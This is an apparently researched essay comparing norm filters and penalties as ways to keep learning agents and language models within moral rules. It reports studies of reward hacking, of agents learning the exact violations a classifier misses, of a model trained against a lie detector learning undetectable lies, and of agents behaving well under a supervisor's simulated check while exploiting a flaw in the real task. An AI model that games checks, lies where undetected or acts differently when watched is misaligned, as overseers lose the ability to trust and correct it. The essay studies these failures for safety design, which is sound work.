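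Keeping the penalty or constraint in place doesn't entirely solve the problem if the task changes. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of household tasks in which it had to keep from tipping a coffee mug. One standard method enforced this constraint throughout, but violations still jumped when the task changed from turning a faucet to pressing a button, and again when the arm later returned to the button.

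A second method subtracted a penalty for tipping the mug and also discouraged changes to the network weights that had mattered for earlier tasks. It avoided the jumps, but the arm succeeded at only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for the standard method. This is weak evidence for the method, because an arm that fails so often may have fewer chances to tip the mug.

### Language models that lose their restraint

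Companies usually train language models to refuse harmful requests before other developers adapt them into agents. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested what happens to those refusals when a developer trains the model further on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding. Three of their results, before and after this training:

| Model and domain | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
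|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Some of the increase in completed harmful tasks probably comes from greater skill, since a model that can barely use a website can't do much damage on one. Qwen refused more often after the training but still completed four times as many harmful tasks. But Llama and Gemini refused less often, which suggests a real loss of restraint.

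These models learned by imitating demonstrations. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) studies a case closer to that of an agent that learns from task reward alone. The researchers trained models to answer questions with a search tool and rewarded them for correct answers in the right format. When the trained models were led to search before they could refuse, their search queries were up to about 69% less safe than those of the original models. An ordinary test would have missed this damage, because the Qwen models' refusal scores stayed at about 92 out of 100.

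Both papers offer remedies, one applied during training and the other at decision time. Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the search training, based on internal activity associated with harmful queries. Within 200 training steps, this restored the original level of safety without making the answers less accurate. Hahm and colleagues inserted a short text at the start of the model's response. Inserting "I can't" made Llama refuse every harmful web task, but also cut its success on useful ones from 22% to 10%. Wordings found by an automated search increased refusals with almost no loss of useful work.

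### Norm models that read the rules

Replacing the norm model also takes some work if it is an ordinary classifier. Such a classifier learns the norms from thousands of labelled examples rather than from written rules, so new norms require new labels and more training. A newer kind of classifier takes the written rules as input each time it is used, so a designer can change its norms by editing the text.

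OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a written set of rules and a piece of content, reason about how the rules apply, and give a verdict. OpenAI calls the rules a "policy", but "rulebook" is clearer here because an agent's policy is something else. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally and often starts a new product with strict rules, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

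The models are much better at applying one rulebook than several. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), when the models had to apply several rulebooks at once, the larger one got every verdict right for only 46.3% of items and the smaller one for 43.6%. On an older moderation dataset, both scored 82.9% on F1, which combines missed violations and false alarms. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. It also says the models are slow and need a lot of computation, which matters for a norm filter because it needs so many verdicts. OpenAI deals with this by using small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs the slower check.

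Rules with exceptions are harder still. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations and long rulebooks and asked which rules each conversation broke. The table shows how often each model identified exactly the set of broken rules.

| Rulebook | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | The same model, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
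| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| Rules in an invented framework | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

A norm filter's task is easier than this, since it only has to detect whether an action breaks any rule. The rulebooks were also long, with 16 to 33 rules on average. Still, the middle row is worrying because moral norms have many exceptions. Checking one rule at a time helps a great deal, but it requires many more verdicts, and someone has to put the relevant exceptions beside each rule.

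Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether editing the rulebook changes a classifier's verdict. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule, and checked whether the classifier now passed the conversation. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to read custom rules, passed only 36% of them. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, passed 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules alone cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

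They didn't run this test on OpenAI's models, which reason before answering and might do better. But the result means that a designer who deletes a rule can't assume the classifier will stop enforcing it. The classifier may continue to do so because of its own training, and the agent will then keep losing options that the new rules allow. A designer should test each edit on examples whose verdict ought to change.

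### Who gets to change the norms

When norms are easy to replace, people can correct mistakes and adapt an agent to its setting. Mujtaba and colleagues defend their reversed filter by arguing that the original training may have targeted the wrong behavior, or that a behavior that is wrong in one setting may be desirable in another. An agent playing a spy, for instance, may have to deceive people. OpenAI gives the example of a video game forum that wants its own rules about posts on cheating.

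Because the norms are so easy to change, whoever runs the agent can also drop them altogether. OpenAI says in its announcement that "The developer always decides what policy to use", and the models' open license allows anyone to modify them. In the MACHIAVELLI filter, one setting for each kind of violation determines whether the filter steers the agent away from it or toward it. An operator who reverses the setting for killing gets an agent that looks for chances to kill, and a better classifier makes the agent better at finding them.

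Training norms into an agent offers some protection against their removal, because an operator who can edit a rulebook may not be able to retrain the agent. But the protection is slight. In Hahm and colleagues' scenario, developers unintentionally weaken the norms by training the agent on harmless tasks. Someone trying to remove them would presumably find it easier.

Whether it's good that a filter's norms are easy to replace depends on who controls the filter. If a hospital runs the agent and its ethics board approves each edit, changing the norms in an afternoon is a clear advantage. If anyone can download the agent, it's better to train in the few norms that should hold everywhere, such as the one against killing, and leave only the local ones to the filter. The designer would then have to include the penalty in every later round of training and test those norms again after each round.

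## Which choice rewards the agent for finding the classifier's mistakes

A penalty rewards an agent for finding the norm model's mistakes, because the agent gains from any violation the model misses. A filter does the same if it is on during training, so the common argument that filters avoid this problem is true only of filters added after training. Even without any learning, a policy that always picks the most valuable permitted action will commit missed violations much more often than one that picks at random.

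### Selection without learning

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions. Two are violations, and these two have the highest task value. The filter misses each violation with probability 0.1 and never flags an acceptable action.

If the agent picks a permitted action at random, it seldom breaks the norm. The filter lets one violation through 18% of the time, which leaves nine permitted actions, and both violations through 1% of the time, which leaves ten. The chance of a violation is therefore

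0.18 × 1/9 + 0.01 × 2/10 ≈ 2.2%

If the agent instead picks the best permitted action, it commits a violation whenever the filter misses at least one:

1 − 0.9² = 19%

The filter makes the same mistakes in both cases, but the second agent breaks the norm almost nine times as often because the actions it values most are violations. The agent hasn't adapted to the filter, and a policy that learned from points alone before anyone installed the filter would do the same.

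The effect depends on a conflict between the task and the norm. If the two violations had the lowest task value, the agent that picks the best action would never commit them.

### Learning where the mistakes are

Suppose there are five such rooms, and the agent chooses one to enter. The norm model always classifies a given action the same way, so it repeats its mistakes.

If the filter is added after training, the agent has already settled on a room, and that room has a 19% chance of containing a missed violation. An agent that trains with the filter on can try all five rooms, and the chance that at least one contains a missed violation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If one does, the agent learns that this room gives more reward than the others and goes there in every game.

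A large penalty leads to the same 65%. The penalized agent loses points for every violation the classifier flags and none for those it misses, so it also learns to commit violations the classifier misses.

The result changes if the mistakes vary from one visit to the next, as they did when the wording of an action misled the norm model in Superhero World. Then no room is better than another, and the filter lets a violation through on 19% of visits. The penalized agent still loses points for nine out of ten violations, so a large enough penalty makes it avoid violations altogether.

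| Arrangement | Chance of a violation, fixed mistakes | Chance of a violation, varying mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter added after training | 19% | 19% |
| Filter present in training | 65% | 19% |
| Large penalty | 65% | 0% |

A better norm model helps, but giving the agent more rooms to choose from can cancel the improvement. If the miss rate falls from 10% to 1%, an agent that learns among five rooms finds a miss 10% of the time. With 20 rooms, it finds one 33% of the time, a higher rate than with the original filter in a single room.

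The incentive is also about as strong under a ban as under a large penalty. In the road example, stealing the key is worth 10 points and taking the long road is worth 7. An agent under a strict ban gains 3 points if it finds a form of theft that the norm model misses, and so does an agent with a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 2, the agent already steals openly and takes the penalty, so finding a miss gains it only 2 points. Some robotics researchers also penalize the agent each time a filter corrects it, which makes a miss more attractive because a missed violation avoids that penalty too.

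Penalties probably do create more pressure in one respect. If the penalty is proportional to the norm model's score, an agent gains a little reward each time it shifts towards an action with a slightly lower score, so it can approach a mistake in small steps. A thresholded ban doesn't reward these steps, because it blocks an action that scores 0.8 just as it blocks one that scores 0.9.

The learning rule also matters. Langlois and Everitt proved that a Q-learning agent ends up ignoring a soft filter that occasionally lets each violation through. It therefore values all five rooms equally. Under a strict ban, it learns the value of the missed violation but not of the blocked ones.

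Training methods that evaluate a policy only by its total reward can produce agents that evade a supervisor's check. In another experiment by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and stopped the agent in the real task if the policy had exploited a flaw in the reward there. In all 100 training runs, agents using evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agents exploited it in both, and the supervisor stopped them.

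### A learned filter in three Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) provides the most direct evidence on filters present in training. A person watched an agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have led to what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person, and it took over the blocking while the agent continued to learn.

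In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The classifier blocked every attempt, even by an agent that had previously earned points for going there. It also blocked every catastrophe in Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was the agent shooting its own barriers.

Road Runner was harder because the catastrophe, losing a life on the first level, can happen in many ways, and agents sometimes learn to die on purpose because repeating the level earns them more points. An early version of the classifier kept deaths low for most of training. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way to die that the classifier didn't recognize, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no filter.

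Saunders and colleagues also subtracted points for each blocked action, so they tested a filter combined with a penalty. But the game itself rewarded the deaths the filter missed, so an agent without the penalty would have had the same reason to seek them. Road Runner is the best guide to norms of the three games, because moral violations take many forms.

"Trial without Error" also describes agents that lost points for catastrophes but were free to cause them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best possible score, yet the agents never stopped causing catastrophes in any of the three games. In Pong, the agent seems to have avoided the bottom of the screen for so long that it forgot why and tried going there again. A filter prevents this kind of relapse, so the filter's failure in Road Runner doesn't make penalties the safer choice.

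### How far sampling can move a policy

Researchers who study language models measure optimization pressure by the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The usual decision-time method is best-of-n sampling: the model produces n candidate answers, a classifier scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the limit

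KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. The true figure can be lower, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a way to estimate it.

Choosing the best of n candidates can make any answer at most n times as likely as before. If a model would commit some violation once in 10,000 answers, choosing the best of 64 raises the rate to at most 0.64%. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. If the violation earns the highest reward, enough training can make the model commit it nearly every time.

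Suppose the agent in the ten-action room draws n permitted actions at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the one with the highest task value. Violations then rise with n.

| Actions drawn | Limit on KL divergence | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 7.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16.2% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 19.0% |

Most of the increase in the chance of a missed violation happens by n = 16, when the agent is already likely to draw one if it exists. The chance can't rise above 19%, because the other 81% of cases contain no missed violations.

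The limit applies to each choice, though, and an agent makes many of them. If it takes the best of 4 options at each of 20 steps, the divergences can add up to 12.7, the same limit as for choosing the best of about 900,000 complete playthroughs. Selection at decision time therefore keeps the divergence small for a chatbot that gives one answer, but not necessarily for an agent in a long game.

### When a higher score stops being better

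An agent trained with a norm penalty maximizes the task reward minus a penalty for violations the classifier flags. The designer wants the penalty to track real violations, so the agent's objective is a proxy for the designer's. Past some point, increasing the proxy can make the true result worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model, a classifier that scores answers by how much people would like them, as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed two curves:

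best-of-n sampling: true score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the size of the smaller reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses all of its gain by twice that distance. The second declines more slowly, losing all of its gain by about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

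Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model was hardly better than chance.

They also warn against comparing the two methods by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement and the same amount of over-optimization. When they compared the methods by score on the smaller reward model, the two looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The 0.64 for the best of 4 therefore shows that one sampling step is limited, but it can't show that a filter is a certain number of times safer than a penalty.

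Later work confirms that over-optimization can happen without training. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. Likewise, the highest-scoring answer out of thousands is often one the classifier has overrated.

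They prove that, for best-of-n sampling and some similar methods, the true score has at most one turning point as n grows. They call a rise followed by a fall inevitable, but the theorem also allows the score to keep rising, keep falling, or fall and then rise. In their experiments, some trained reward models produced the rise and fall. When a reward model always conflicted with the true score, the best policy was to ignore it.

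*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on grade-school math problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers grew. A correction based on pessimism, which means distrusting uncertain scores, kept accuracy rising.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of training data can support. If M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

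√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further brings no benefit and may do harm. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data using reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers. The formula fitted closely, as did a version without the square root, which was statistically no worse for the smallest reward models.

In either version, the improvement grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n sampling with an idealized form of reinforcement learning. More labels for the norm model would therefore probably bring diminishing returns for both filters and penalties.

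Some mistakes appear only because the agent learns. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines answers that scored higher after reinforcement learning than before. In several settings, a correct judge rejected a larger share of these answers than of answers overall. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from new failures.

Reward models rank answers by quality, while a norm model usually only has to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, so the exact curves may not carry over. Another difference is that an agent with a norm filter chooses actions by their task value, not by the norm model's score. That should reduce the pressure to find the norm model's mistakes when violations don't help with the task, and increase it when violations are the best way to earn points.

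### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran the closest experiment to a norm penalty with an error-prone classifier. The norm was honesty. They built 65,000 examples in which a chatbot could answer a question truthfully or lie by contradicting information it had been given. They trained a lie detector on 5% of these examples, using the internal activity of the language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

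Simulated raters then compared the answers. They valued an undetected lie at 2 points, the truth at 1, and a detected lie at −1, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected one only 5% of the time. The researchers trained the chatbot on these preferences with one of two methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. In DPO, it learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers and doesn't try out its own.

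| Training method | Lies that the detector caught when labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies. Below that threshold, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% for detectors of realistic quality.

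The 93% would make no sense if the detector's misses were random. If it caught a share p of lies at random, a lie would be worth an average of

2 × (1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

At a catch rate of 57%, a lie earns 0.29 points on average, compared with 1 for the truth, so the model should have learned to be honest. Instead, it learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector consistently missed. As in the five-room example with fixed mistakes, a penalty that looks large enough on average may not deter an agent that can learn which violations go unpunished.

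Cundy and Gleave limited how far training could change the policy by penalizing KL divergence from a model that had first learned from the preferred answers. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but under a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

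Cundy and Gleave did not test a filter, so we can't tell from their experiment which arrangement is safer. It does show that the outcome depends heavily on whether the agent explores. DPO probably did better here because the model could not try different lies and see how they scored. Preventing that exploration isn't complete protection, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in performance with DPO and similar methods.

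The study also used only one dataset, in which a lie always contradicted the information in front of the model. Most norms are less clear-cut, and a norm model that catches 95% of violations would be unusual. The norm model in Jiminy Cricket caught at most about 80%.

### A second classifier for evaluation

One remedy is to keep a separate classifier out of training and use it only to evaluate the finished agent. Cundy and Gleave recommend this for lie detectors. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for this approach with simple arithmetic.

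Suppose 10% of the methods for training an AI system produce one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of these good systems and 10% of the bad ones. If the developer trains a system to pass the test, and passing is easy to learn without becoming good, then a system that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being good. If the developer instead trains without the test, discards every system that fails it, and tries another method each time, the chance is

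(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

On average, the developer would have to train between five and six systems to get one that passes.

The second result depends on the attempts being independent. One commenter objects that training methods probably succeed or fail together, so trying another one helps less. This objection matters a great deal for norm models, because an agent that retrains against the same norm model will probably find the same miss again. The designer therefore has to change something that affects the misses, such as the norm model's training data. Using the held-out classifier's scores to guide the next attempt also makes it less useful as a check, because this slowly trains the agent against it.

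The remedy also depends on good agents being reasonably common and the test being reasonably accurate. If only 1% of agents are good, and good agents are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, an agent that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should use some measures in training and hold others in reserve, because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of good behavior. It makes sense for a designer with two norm models to use one for the penalty or filter and keep the other for testing. The two should have different training data, and ideally different designs, because a test model that makes the same mistakes as the first will pass the violations the agent has learned. A filter also needs a separate test model, because if the filter's own norm model counts the violations,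 the count will leave out every violation that model missed.

### Correcting the mistakes that agents find

When an agent finds a violation that the classifier misses, the designer also learns where the classifier is wrong. After the failure in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the classifier's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 with no filter.

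In the five-room example, the norm model misses one violation on average, so a few rounds of correction would probably be enough. Real environments allow far more actions, and each correction may only lead the agent to another violation that the model misses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how quickly this cycle ends. In each of four rounds, they collected new judgements on the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimized the language model against it.

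Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most versions improved little after the third. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds to date worked much better than using only the newest data. Restarting the language model from the original each round was also more reliable than continuing from the previous round's model, which often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

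That last result slightly favors filters, because correcting a penalty may require retraining the agent from scratch, while a corrected filter takes effect immediately.

Researchers can also look for mistakes before an agent finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a program that learns to generate answers that a reward model wrongly scores highly. Adding these answers to the reward model's training data made the model harder to exploit. The paper also notes that combining several reward models, another common remedy, slowed over-optimization in earlier studies but did not prevent it. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained with reward models hardened this way tended to drift less from their starting point, and a language model acting as judge preferred their answers. Stronger hardening did not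 significantly increase that preference further.

### Limiting how far the policy can move

A designer can also stop the optimization before it does harm. With a penalty, designers usually do this by also penalizing KL divergence from the starting policy. With best-of-n sampling, they can choose a smaller n or pick a candidate at random, giving those with higher scores a higher chance. Khalaf and colleagues show how to find the best setting using a sample of answers that have both the classifier's scores and correct scores. For a norm filter, a designer would need people to label a sample of the permitted actions the agent ranks highest, because selection concentrates the classifier's misses there.

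Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they note that this may depend on their settings. At any given distance from the starting policy, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it. In the lie-detector study, the model was mostly honest with a strong KL penalty and mostly dishonest without one. These findings are compatible, because stopping early helps if the starting model is already fairly honest.

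How well a KL limit prevents violations therefore depends heavily on the starting policy. Suppose the designer limits the KL divergence to 0.64, the same as for choosing the best of 4. If the starting policy steals the guard's key half the time, an agent within this limit can still steal it 99% of the time. If the starting policy steals it 1% of the time, the agent can steal it at most 26% of the time. Many text-game agents start out choosing almost at random, so the limit would mostly preserve random behavior. It would help more with a language model that has already learned to behave well.
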